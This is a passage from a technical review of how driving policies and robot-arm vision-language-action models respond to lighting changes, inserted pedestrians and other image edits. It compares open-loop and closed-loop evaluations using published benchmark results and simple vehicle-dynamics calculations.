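The researchers rely on Flux to preserve the road layout and do not report measuring how well it does this. Some styles are also partly relevant to driving. The snow instruction specifies reduced visibility and snow-covered ground, which can hide lane markings, and the rain instruction specifies slippery ground.

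With frozen DINOv3 features, the planners lost only about 1% on the same images, which answers much of this objection. If Flux had often moved or hidden the road, these planners would have done badly too. The restyled images must therefore still contain nearly everything needed to plan a good path, so most of the standard planners' loss comes from the planners themselves.

The share of LTF's paths that stayed on the drivable area fell from 92.4% to 87.5%, so caution can't explain its loss either. For GTRS-Dense, the main driving measure that changed most was progress, which fell from 81.8 to 75.9, and in one example it planned almost to stop. Some of this slowing may be sensible in bad weather.

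### A driving VLA's path and its reasons

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied eight changes, including darkening, to the camera images given to Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. For each of 1,996 scenes, they compared the model's planned path and written explanation with those it produced from the original images.

| Change | Rise in average error | Explanations changed | Paths changed by over 5 m |
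|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Brightness reduced to 40% | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness raised to 160% | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, in grey levels, and the 5 metres are again the combined deviation at 64 points, or about 0.6 metres per point. The average error rose most when the car had to obey a stop signal or follow another vehicle.

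The path tended to change when the explanation did. The combined deviation averaged 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, or roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. In one example, the original explanation was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. After severe noise was added, the explanation was that nothing needed attention and the car would keep its lane.

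The researchers counted any changed word as a changed explanation, but harmless rewording seems to be rare, since they report that 98.9% of the changes affected a word for an action or an object. Random sampling is a bigger concern. The researchers used the same random seed for both images, but the model draws each word according to its probabilities, so a tiny change in the image can still change which word is drawn. Suppose the model writes "keep lane" whenever the random number is below the probability of that phrase. If the number is 0.59, lowering the probability from 0.60 to 0.58 is enough to change the stated action. To separate this effect from real sensitivity to light, the study would need to report how often the output changes on the same image with a different random seed.

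A change in the explanation might serve as a warning, since it caught 65% of the path changes above 5 metres and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. However, detecting a change requires an undamaged copy of the image for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have. The correlation also doesn't show that the path follows from the stated reason, since both may depend on the same internal features. But when the researchers suppressed the explanation, the average error on unaltered images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres, so writing it seems to help planning.

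### Frozen features and random patches

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six simple image filters to protect Alpamayo R1, and none made a statistically significant difference. The evidence for using frozen foundation-model features is much stronger, and the clearest comes from a further comparison by Wang and colleagues. They built two versions of LTF on the same DINOv3 network, froze the network in one, and let driving training change it in the other. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On the restyled images, the frozen version scored 84.5 and the other scored 79.9. Training on driving can therefore undo much of a good image model's robustness.

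Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14 gave a gain of 11.8 points, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger one from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points.

Using foundation models also increases running time. The small ViT took 17 milliseconds per frame, the version with DINO features about 40, and the one with BLIP-2 features 2.4 seconds.

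In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) tried to make BLIP-2 features faster to compute and more robust. BLIP-2 describes each of 256 image patches with a list of numbers that also carries information about the rest of the image. The researchers suspected that policies learn accidental patterns from this overlap. Their method, stochastic patch selection, describes only a random half of the patches in each frame and fills the rest with zeros, so the policy can't depend on any particular patch.

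They trained on rural roads on dry summer days and tested in 14 other environments in VISTA. The scores are the share of a roughly 20-second run that the car drove without failing. All the rows below except snow are for summer. In each of the five named environments, the other cars were also of types not seen in training.

| Environment | No foundation model | BLIP-2, all patches | BLIP-2, random half |
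|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry night | 30% | 89% | 92% |
| Rural, winter snow | 14% | 96% | 99% |
| Urban, dry day | 55% | 62% | 82% |
| Urban, rainy day | 69% | 81% | 83% |
| Urban, dry night | 45% | 78% | 87% |
| Average of all 14 | 55% | 84% | 90% |

Foundation-model features account for nearly all the improvement at night and in snow on rural roads, while random selection helped most on dry urban roads. Here too, four of the paper's five policies, including the three in the table, did worse on dry urban roads than in urban rain, which somewhat supports the suspicion that the dry recordings were harder. The researchers chose the random-half version as the best of nine on these same tests, so 90% may slightly overstate its performance. Eight of the nine beat the all-patches policy, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The gain fits the idea that the all-patches policy had relied on accidental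 patterns, but the tests didn't check this directly.

The team then ran the policy on a full-size car, a 2019 Lexus RX 450h, without further training. In daylight it followed the lane on a rural road in a public park. In a dim underground garage without clear lanes, it drove correctly past parked cars, cones and boxes. The trial shows that a policy trained in VISTA can drive a real car in at least two places, but not that random selection helped, because the paper reports no comparison run with another policy. The paper also gives no distances, speeds or numbers of safety-driver interventions, although it names interventions as the measure for real-world tests. Speed matters because feature extraction takes 1.1 seconds per frame by the paper's timings. At that rate, a car travelling at 5 metres per second would cover more than 5 metres between updates.

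### Robot arms

Benchmarks for robot arms can change the lighting while leaving every object in place. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on simulated tasks, such as picking up a named object, and varied seven factors separately. According to *DIVA* (2026), the full set has 10,030 variants, of which 1,142 concern lighting. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

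| Model | Unchanged | Lighting | Background | Camera position | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% |

Across all ten models, changing the lighting lowered scores by an average of 30 percentage points and changing the background by 23, while changing the camera position or the arm's starting pose lowered them by about 60 each. Camera position and starting pose matter to the task in a way that lighting does not, because a different starting pose requires different movements, and after the camera moves, the policy must relate the same pixels to different places.

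Lighting changes lowered scores by between 6 and 72 points depending on the model, and this range matters more than the average. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the variation to cameras on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less with the light. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one, which supports this explanation. OpenVLA also lacks a wrist camera but lost 72 points, so training and design must matter too.

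By 2026, several newer models were much less sensitive to lighting than earlier ones, but moving the camera still caused many failures. Success was 98.3% under changed lighting and 69.7% with a moved camera in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), 94.9% and 65.7% in *RoboSeed* (2026), and 86.8% and 60.9% in *ΔWAM* (2026). The gap was largest in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where changing the lighting lowered success by 1.6 points and moving the camera lowered it by 78.8. *RoboSeed* notes that the categories differ in difficulty, so these gaps don't establish that changes in viewpoint are inherently harder to handle than changes in lighting.

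In both robot arm control and driving, some policies fail badly when the light changes and others barely react. Sensitivity to light is therefore avoidable in camera-based control, and depends on the policy's visual features and cameras.

A robot arm's score can also stay stable for a bad reason. Rewording the instructions hardly affected some models, but Fei and colleagues found that one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, was ignoring the instructions. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all. When they asked for a different object, the arm often still went for the original one, and success fell almost to zero.

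### Average losses and flips

Average scores can hide flips. Let e(p) be the distance between a plan p and the driver's path, and let p′ be the plan after the image changes. By the triangle inequality,

|e(p′) − e(p)| ≤ d(p, p′).

The error changes by at most as much as the plan does, and it may stay the same even when the plan changes a lot. If the original plan runs 1 metre to the left of the driver's path and the new one runs 1 metre to the right, the plan has moved by 2 metres but the error is still 1 metre. Averaging across scenes hides more changes, because an improvement in one scene cancels a deterioration in another, as happened when Alpamayo R1's images were darkened.

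Scores from complete drives are also hard to convert into flip rates. A single wrong command beside a kerb can end a run at step 20 of 200 and reduce its score to 10%. A policy that flips on every tenth frame may still score 100%, because the car's inertia dampens each error.

Success rates on robot tasks also hide how many individual outcomes changed. If an arm completes 900 of 1,000 tasks in normal light and 850 in dim light, the outcome may have changed on 50 tasks, all of them new failures, or on 250, with 150 new failures and 100 new successes. Even a full list of the changed outcomes would include some due to chance, as in the simulated drives with garbled text.

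## Comparing the effect of lighting with that of a pedestrian

Darkening the camera images shifted half of Alpamayo R1's plans by more than about 0.6 metres per point. One way to judge whether that is a lot is to compare it with how far the same policy's plans move in response to something that does matter, such as a pedestrian near its path. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a study from September 2026, made this comparison for six released policies. For every policy, darkening the image moved the plans further on average than removing the pedestrian did. The policies could be reacting too much to light, too little to pedestrians, or both.

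### Three versions of each frame

The researchers took frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and gave each policy the original, a copy without the pedestrian and a darkened copy. Such copies are called counterfactual edits, which are versions of a real scene with one thing changed. The ratios below come from frames in nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. The researchers also used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore.

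To remove a pedestrian, the team outlined the person and had an inpainting network fill the area with plausible background. For DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six policies that also uses lidar, they deleted the laser points on the person as well. Inpainting patches of empty road had only 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, so traces of the editing explain little of the response.

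The night-style edit is a formula applied to every pixel. If f is a pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 1, the new value is

f′ = clip[0.45 · (sat f)^2.2 · τ + noise].

Here "sat" reduces the colour saturation to 45%, τ is a blue tint, the noise has a standard deviation of 7 grey levels out of 255, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The saturation step does not change a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5, because grey has no saturation. Raising 0.5 to the power 2.2 gives 0.218, and multiplying by 0.45 gives 0.098, so the pixel has about a fifth of its original value before tint and noise are added.

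The formula shrinks differences in brightness proportionally more in the dark parts of an image. On a scale of 0 to 255, a lane marking at 200 on asphalt at 100 becomes 67 on 15, which is still easy to see. A person in dark clothes at 50, in front of a shadow at 30, becomes 3 on 1, and noise hides the difference. An independent object detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and in 89.9% of the darkened ones. In about a tenth of the darkened images, the edit may therefore have destroyed information that the policy needed.

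### The ratio of the two effects

Each plan covers 2.5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, which makes 26 points. The displacement between plans X and Y is the average gap between matching points:

D(X, Y) = (1/26) · Σₜ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖.

If two plans follow the same straight line at speeds that differ by 0.4 metres per second, the gap grows from zero to 1 metre, and D is 0.5 metres.

Let F be the displacement caused by removing the pedestrian and I the displacement caused by the night edit. The study's causal faithfulness ratio is the average F divided by the average I. If, hypothetically, removing the pedestrian moved the plans by 0.3 metres on average and the night edit moved them by 1 metre, the ratio would be 0.3. Displacements of 3 and 10 centimetres would give the same ratio, although that policy would hardly react to either edit.

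| Policy | Ratio | Planned speed in the dark | Average distance from the pedestrian in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m |

Removing the pedestrian moved the plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the night edit did, and the 95% confidence interval for every policy lies below 1. Among the edits that the detector had confirmed, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64. Lost pedestrians therefore explain part of the lighting effect but not most of it.

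Another of the study's measures gives a rough idea of the distances. It scores a policy's steadiness as exp(−F/0.5 m) in frames where the pedestrian calls for no reaction. The six scores, from 0.44 to 0.84, correspond to displacements (F) of about 0.41 to 0.09 metres. If F is similar in the frames used for the ratio, the night edit moved the plans by about 0.3 metres for AutoVLA and 1.8 metres for SimLingo, with the others in between. On a straight road, 0.3 metres corresponds to a speed difference of about 0.25 metres per second, which few testers would call a flip. The 1.8 metres corresponds to a speed difference of more than 1.4 metres per second, or a marked change of direction.

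### Faster in the dark

Darkness can justify some change in the plan. Slowing from 8 to 7.2 metres per second at night is enough to produce a displacement of 1 metre. If the pedestrian is standing safely on the pavement, removing them should not change the plan at all, so a perfect driver's ratio on that frame would be zero. The formula applies even when the pedestrian doesn't call for a reaction, so the study's benchmark for a sound policy, a ratio above 1, is too strict for some frames.

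However, caution doesn't explain what most of these policies did. DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to drive 12 to 37% faster in the darkened images, and their plans came closer to the pedestrian. Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA hardly changed their overall speed, so their plans must have shifted sideways, or sped up in some frames and slowed down in others. Only DiffusionDriveV2 slowed noticeably and kept a greater distance. The night edit didn't change DiffusionDriveV2's lidar data, which may have helped, but one policy is too few to tell, and it was also trained differently from the original DiffusionDrive.

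In the unedited frames, DiffusionDrive's plans covered only half the distance that the human driver did, so even a 37% increase would leave it slower than the human. The faster plan may not be dangerous in itself, but darkness is not a good reason to speed up.

### How often the policies avoided the pedestrian

A low ratio might also reflect a weak response to pedestrians. The car was standing still in most of the 246 NAVSIM scenes, so to test this the researchers ran each scene at the recorded speed and again as if the car were travelling at 4 and at 8 metres per second. Running six policies on each scene at all three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian in view came within 1 metre of where the pedestrian would be. A response counted as genuine avoidance if putting the pedestrian in view moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres and increased its average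 distance from the pedestrian by at least 0.5 metres. Only 15 of these 787 cases, or 1.9%, met both conditions.

The 1.9% may be too low, because average distance is a poor test of braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and a pedestrian is standing 8 metres ahead in its path. A plan that ignores the pedestrian reaches them after one second and ends 12 metres past them, so its average distance from them is about 5 metres. A plan that stops 2 metres short has an average of only about 3 metres, because the car stays close to the pedestrian. The printed formula would therefore count the safe stop as a move towards the pedestrian.

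Other figures in the study that don't have this problem also show a weak response. In the 787 cases, making the pedestrian visible changed the median planned distance by at most 8 centimetres for any policy, so braking can't have been common. On the nuScenes frames at 8 metres per second, DiffusionDriveV2's plans hit the pedestrian in 3.1% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 6.1% when it was not. SimLingo's collision rate was higher when the pedestrian was visible (40.5%) than when it was not (36.6%).

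The study also reports that the plans did not consistently move away from the pedestrian. At the recorded speed, removing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres and by more than the night edit did in 121 cases. With the pedestrian present, the plan was farther from them in 43 of these cases and closer in 42. Most of the plans that moved closer came from SimLingo, which moved closer in 32 cases and away in 13. If both counts use the same threshold, the other five policies moved away in 30 cases and closer in 10. SimLingo was trained in the CARLA simulator, so real images differed from those it was trained on.

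### Predictions for a second city

The team wrote down seven predictions based on the 88 Boston frames before analysing the 148 from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Four of them held. The night edit again had a larger effect than the pedestrian on every policy, and SimLingo again collided most. The policies also ranked in roughly the same order by planned distance and by steadiness.

The evidence is stronger for the ordering by planned distance than for the ordering by steadiness. The test covered five policies and left out Alpamayo 1.5, which came out after the team had registered its predictions. The rank correlation was 0.90 for planned distance and 0.60 for steadiness, and 0.60 was exactly the registered minimum. Of the 120 possible orders of five policies, 21 reach at least 0.60, so a random order would meet that minimum 17.5% of the time.

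One of the failed predictions was that more than 70% of the numerical results would stay within their Boston confidence intervals; only 60% did. A tester could therefore expect lighting to have a larger effect than the pedestrian again in a new city, but couldn't rely on the factor being the same. The cameras and the night edit were the same in both cities, so the test doesn't show whether the result would hold with a different edit.

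### The strength of the edit

The study used only one, strong level of darkening, which cuts mid-grey to a fifth of its value, whereas Priyadershi and Frtunikj reduced brightness to 40%. If a plan's shift were proportional to the strength of the edit, halving the strength would double the ratios, to between 0.46 and 0.94. At a third of the strength, the ratios for AutoVLA and DiffusionDriveV2 would exceed 1. Real policies may not respond in proportion, so the test would need to be repeated at several strengths to establish how the ratios change.

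Random sampling is a less serious problem because it adds to both displacements and so tends to pull the ratio towards 1. It can't explain a ratio as low as 0.23.

Another option is to measure both effects against a fixed reference. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* uses the shift when all the cameras go blank, which averaged 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. The tester doesn't have to choose how strong to make a blank image. Expressing the effects of lighting and of a pedestrian as separate percentages of that shift would show which of the two was out of proportion.

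### Deleting road users that don't matter

An earlier study, *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), shows how much such a ratio depends on the size of the irrelevant change. The researchers tested models that forecast the path of one of Waymo's automated cars. The models' input is a map and a list of road users with their positions and speeds, so the researchers could delete a road user without retouching an image. Five people reviewed each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any of them thought it influenced the driver. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant.

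Each model makes six forecasts, and its error is the average distance between the path the car actually took and the closest forecast. The table shows the absolute change in this error per scene, averaged over the models.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
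| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting the relevant road users had 2.8 times the effect of deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones, but only 1.1 times the effect of deleting all the irrelevant ones. The models distinguished between the two groups, but the small effects of many irrelevant changes added up. The night edit likewise changes every pixel, while removing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't mean that a policy ignores pedestrians.

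Deleting irrelevant road users should not change a model's forecasts, however many are deleted. In the study, it changed the models' forecast error by 25 to 38%. Most forecasts barely changed, but in a few scenes the error changed by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 metres. Much of this doesn't show up in the average error, because decreases in many scenes partly offset increases in others. The MultiPath++ model's average error rose by only 0.019 metres, while the typical change in a single scene was 0.141 metres.

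The labels are imperfect. In a queue of cars, for example, reviewers were expected to mark only the car directly ahead, although a driver may also watch the brake lights of cars further on. Scenes with very few road users may also have been rare in training. If so, deleting most of the road users from a scene tests how the models respond to unfamiliar input as well as to irrelevant change.

### Ratios inside the network

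*SparseWAM* reports a similar ratio for image encoders, the part of a policy that turns pixels into features. The numerator is the relative change in the features when an editor removes the vehicle ahead or inserts a pedestrian, and the denominator is the change when it turns the scene to night or rain. The ratio was 0.43 for the general-purpose encoder DINOv2, 0.19 for an encoder from a video generator, and 1.41 for the paper's own encoder, which learned from planning tasks and compresses each frame into 16 lists of numbers.

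The size of the change also affects this comparison. DINOv2 describes a frame with 3,936 lists of numbers, and nightfall affects them all, while most have nothing to do with an inserted pedestrian. A low ratio in the features also does not mean that the plan will be unsteady, since the planner can learn to ignore features that vary with light. For instance, Wang and colleagues' planners coped well with restyled images when they used frozen features from DINOv3, a later version of the same encoder.

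### Inserted hazards and removed objects

Several other studies from 2026 measure only the response to relevant changes. They help show whether the policies in *Beyond the Leaderboard* responded weakly to pedestrians because the images were unfamiliar. This was a real possibility, since four of the six policies had not been trained on nuScenes data.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) placed a computer-generated pedestrian or car on the path that the recorded car went on to drive. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, and mostly tested each model on the kind of data it was trained on. The table shows how much the share of safe plans rose, in percentage points, when the model could see a standing pedestrian that the car would otherwise have reached in two seconds.

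| Model | Recordings | Gain in safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.0 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 2.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 17.6 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia | 35.7 |

Alpamayo 1.5 did twice as well on Nvidia's recordings, which resemble its training data, as on NAVSIM, where it received fewer cameras and a different frame rate. Unfamiliar input may therefore explain part of its weak response in the earlier study, but it can't explain the results of the other four models, which were trained on NAVSIM. With a pedestrian crossing, 35% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 centimetres. Even in Alpamayo 1.5's best result, 62% of its plans were unsafe. These tests were open-loop, like all the paired-edit studies here, so they would miss a reaction that builds up as the car replans.

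A policy can change its plan substantially and still respond poorly to a hazard. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to insert hazards such as blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces into nuScenes scenes, and kept 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. The plans of seven policies moved by an average of 1.25 to 2.20 metres, yet between 78% and 92% of the plans still entered the danger zone. AutoVLA's plans moved by 1.97 metres on average, whereas in *ReactBench-AD* they often moved by only 5 centimetres. The two tests used different hazards and recordings, but the editor may also have contributed to the larger shift by altering other parts of the image. Making harmless edits to the same scenes would show how much of the shift came from the editing itself.

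Removing objects one at a time can reveal that a model responds to something irrelevant, provided the effect exceeds the variation between runs. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this for Alpamayo 1 on 210 nuScenes frames. Removing cars, people and traffic lights usually had the largest effect, but in one frame removing a tennis racket did. That is weak evidence of a spurious response, because only 40% of the objects that ranked in the top three stayed there across three random seeds. The researchers also blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, which may have made its plans more erratic.

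### Improving the ratio without reducing flips

Theodoridis and colleagues also showed that a policy can learn to respond to hazards quickly. They retrained the part of ReCogDrive that produces the plan, using scenes with inserted objects. In half of these scenes the object was off the car's path, so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. Before retraining, seeing a hazard increased the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points. After retraining, it increased the share by 41.4 points, and the model's score on ordinary NAVSIM scenes fell by only 0.2 points. The retrained model also braked for animals, which were absent from the retraining scenes.

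Such training would probably raise the ratio of the pedestrian's effect to that of lighting, because the plan would move much further when a pedestrian in the car's path disappeared. But it might not make the plan any steadier when the light changes. The ratio could rise from 0.3 to 3 while the policy still flipped on the same darkened frames. The lighting displacement itself and the share of frames on which it exceeds a stated tolerance are more useful measures of spurious flips.

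## Closed-loop and test-track experiments

A wrong steering angle becomes a wrong manoeuvre only if it lasts long enough to move the car and the policy then fails to steer back. Closed-loop trials can test both conditions, which is impossible with a single recorded image, but few of these trials vary only the lighting.

### How far a wrong angle moves the car

A bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel, gives a rough idea of the distances. Let v be the speed, L the distance between the axles, δ the angle of the front wheel and ψ the car's heading relative to the road. The heading changes at the rate

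dψ/dt = v · tan(δ) / L,

and the car moves sideways at v · sin(ψ).

The table is for a hypothetical car travelling at 15 m/s on a straight road, with 2.7 metres between its axles, wheels that reach the commanded angle at once and tyres that never slip. The policy runs at 20 frames a second, makes a 10° steering error and then steers exactly straight ahead. The table covers errors measured at the road wheels and at the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far, because many studies don't make clear which angle they report.

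| Where the 10° applies | Duration of the error | Change of heading | Sideways movement one second after the error begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road wheels | One frame | 2.8° | 0.7 m |
| Road wheels | One second | 56° | 6.8 m |
| Steering wheel | One frame | 0.2° | 0.05 m |
| Steering wheel | One second | 3.7° | 0.5 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. One wrong frame that turns the road wheels by 10° would take it over the line in about 1.2 seconds. The car moves only 2 centimetres sideways during that frame, but ends it pointing towards the line.

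Real cars would move less. Holding the road wheels at 10° for a second requires a sideways acceleration of 14.7 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can supply. If they can supply 8 m/s², the car moves 3.9 metres, still more than the width of a lane. For the single frame, the steering motor limits the movement more than the tyres do, because it would have to turn the steering wheel by 150° in a twentieth of a second. If the motor can steer the road wheels at only 40° per second, they reach 2° before turning back, and the car drifts sideways at 15 centimetres per second instead of 73.

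### Smoothing, correction and bias

Smoothing alone spreads an error over time without removing it. Suppose a controller blends each new command with its previous output and gives the new command a weight of 0.2. A single 10° command then produces angles of 2°, 1.6°, 1.28° and so on. These still add up to 10°, so the car's heading ends up almost as wrong as without smoothing, although the policy has more time to react. A median filter over the last three commands removes an error lasting one frame, but an error lasting two frames passes through.

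Steering back is more effective. Suppose the policy corrects the road-wheel angle by 2.75° for every metre the car is off-centre and by 0.72° for every degree its heading is off. In the bicycle model, the one-frame error at the road wheels then moves the car by at most 14 centimetres, and after two seconds the car is within 3 centimetres of the centre.

A constant error is harder to correct. With the same policy, a constant error of 1° pushes the car sideways until the correction cancels it at 0.36 metres off-centre. At 2.5° the car settles 0.91 metres off-centre, over the line. If the policy corrects only half as strongly, perhaps because its training data included few off-centre views, these distances double. A change in the light could both add a constant error and weaken the correction, and a test on centred images would detect only the added error.

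### Average error and driving success

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well errors on recorded images predict driving performance. They trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), the network's depth and the training method. The networks controlled only the steering, while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. Each evaluation consisted of 25 drives through traffic to a destination. The correlations below come from a town and weather absent from training.

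| Measure on recorded images | Strength of correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, front camera, with disturbed steering in the recordings | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right, front camera | 0.65 |

The side cameras made the largest difference. Their angled views help test whether the network would steer back after going off course. The exact correlations are less certain, because the researchers counted each network at several stages of training and kept only the half with the lowest errors. Keeping only that half narrows the range of errors, which tends to weaken a correlation.

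Codevilla and colleagues found that adding up errors over consecutive frames did not predict success better than the plain absolute error did. They had expected sustained errors to matter more than brief ones, since random errors only make the car wobble while a steady bias leads to a crash. Adding up the errors may not have helped because the recordings don't include the results of a network's own steering, so the sum counts errors that the network would have corrected.

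The study also compared two networks with similar average errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its drives. The crashing network's steering record includes a large but brief error in a bend, which hardly affects an average over many frames.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a newer policy, TransFuser, on longer CARLA routes. The networks controlled speed as well as steering, and the driving score also penalised collisions and traffic violations. The left, straight or right measure now had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score, while the best established measure reached about 0.61.

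Aich and colleagues raised this to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on frames where the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they switched off random parts of the network and recorded how much its output varied. They also optimised the weights for combining several error measures, and the paper does not describe checking the result on a separate set of networks, so 0.69 may be slightly too high. On long routes with a small physical car, the ordinary absolute error predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted error did.

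### Faults that open-loop tests miss

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same simulated scenes. The study used three models from Udacity's contest (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) and 90 scenarios that varied 32 features, including weather, road shape and traffic. A model passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

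| Model | Failed both | Failed only closed-loop | Failed only open-loop | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 | 40 | 1 | 13 |
| Chauffeur | 15 | 57 | 0 | 18 |
| Komanda | 23 | 53 | 1 | 13 |

Models that passed the open-loop test usually still failed in closed loop (150 of 194 cases, or 77%). Open-loop failure was a better predictor, with 74 of 76 cases also failing in closed loop. But 83% of all closed-loop runs failed, so many of those 74 would have failed anyway.

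In one scenario, every error was below 1° and the car still moved more than 1.5 metres from the centre. This is plausible, because in the bicycle model a constant, uncorrected error of 1° at the road wheels moves a car 1.5 metres sideways in 2.6 seconds at 30 km/h.

The 2.5° threshold is probably too high. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That figure follows if the steering error is treated as an error in the car's direction of travel, as in the billboard study's calculation. In the bicycle model, a constant error of only 0.6° would move the car that far in the same time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more of the missed faults. But a limit of 0.6° would be useless, because the models' average errors on Udacity's ordinary test images were between 0.85° and 1.4°.

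The rank correlation between average steering error and distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for all three models, and this result also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Ul Haq and colleagues then searched for conditions, such as a road type, under which measuring steering error offline would be enough. None of the rules they found predicted agreement between the offline and closed-loop tests with more than 71% accuracy.

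### A small car and its simulated twin

A failure in simulation may not recur on a physical car. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested this in *Mind the Gap!* with a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, and a simulator that reproduced the car, its camera and the room. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and the car drove at up to 1.4 m/s. For each of three network designs (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), the team trained one network on simulated laps and another on physical laps. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

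The researchers next altered the camera images while the car drove. They applied 19 kinds of change at five strengths, plus adversarial patterns, with one lap for each combination. The table shows how many laps a car completed without leaving the track.

| Change to the images | Laps in each setting | Clean laps, simulated | Clean laps, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
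| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Contrast, brightness or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Compression, pixelation or distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 4 | 14 |

The totals for each network and type of change imply that at least 138 of the 197 simulated failures under the 19 ordinary changes (70%), and possibly as many as 94%, also occurred on the physical car. An overlap of 70% could arise by chance, because the physical car failed 72% of all these laps.

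Under the ordinary changes, the physical car recovered less often than the simulated one, returning to the track after 15 of its 206 failures, compared with 45 of 197. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay before the steering responds make physical driving harder. When the images were unaltered, the steering angles had similar distributions in both settings but the cars' positions on the track differed significantly, so similar steering angles don't guarantee that two cars will drive alike.

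Adversarial patterns did less harm on the physical car than in simulation. The researchers attribute this to the greater variability of real images, which makes them harder to attack. They also trained the networks for the car and the simulator on different images, so differences between the networks may explain part of the result.

### Current policies in closed loop

Recent policies plan a path several seconds ahead but follow only the beginning before replanning. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such policies in a simulator that recreates recorded traffic scenes. The table shows results from 421 scenes over eight seconds of driving, with a new plan every half-second. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average score for safety and driving quality.

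| Driver | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 91.1 | 98.9% |
| openpilot | 64.8 | 82.2% |
| RAP | 52.1 | 70.7% |
| LTF | 50.1 | 70.6% |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 61.3% |
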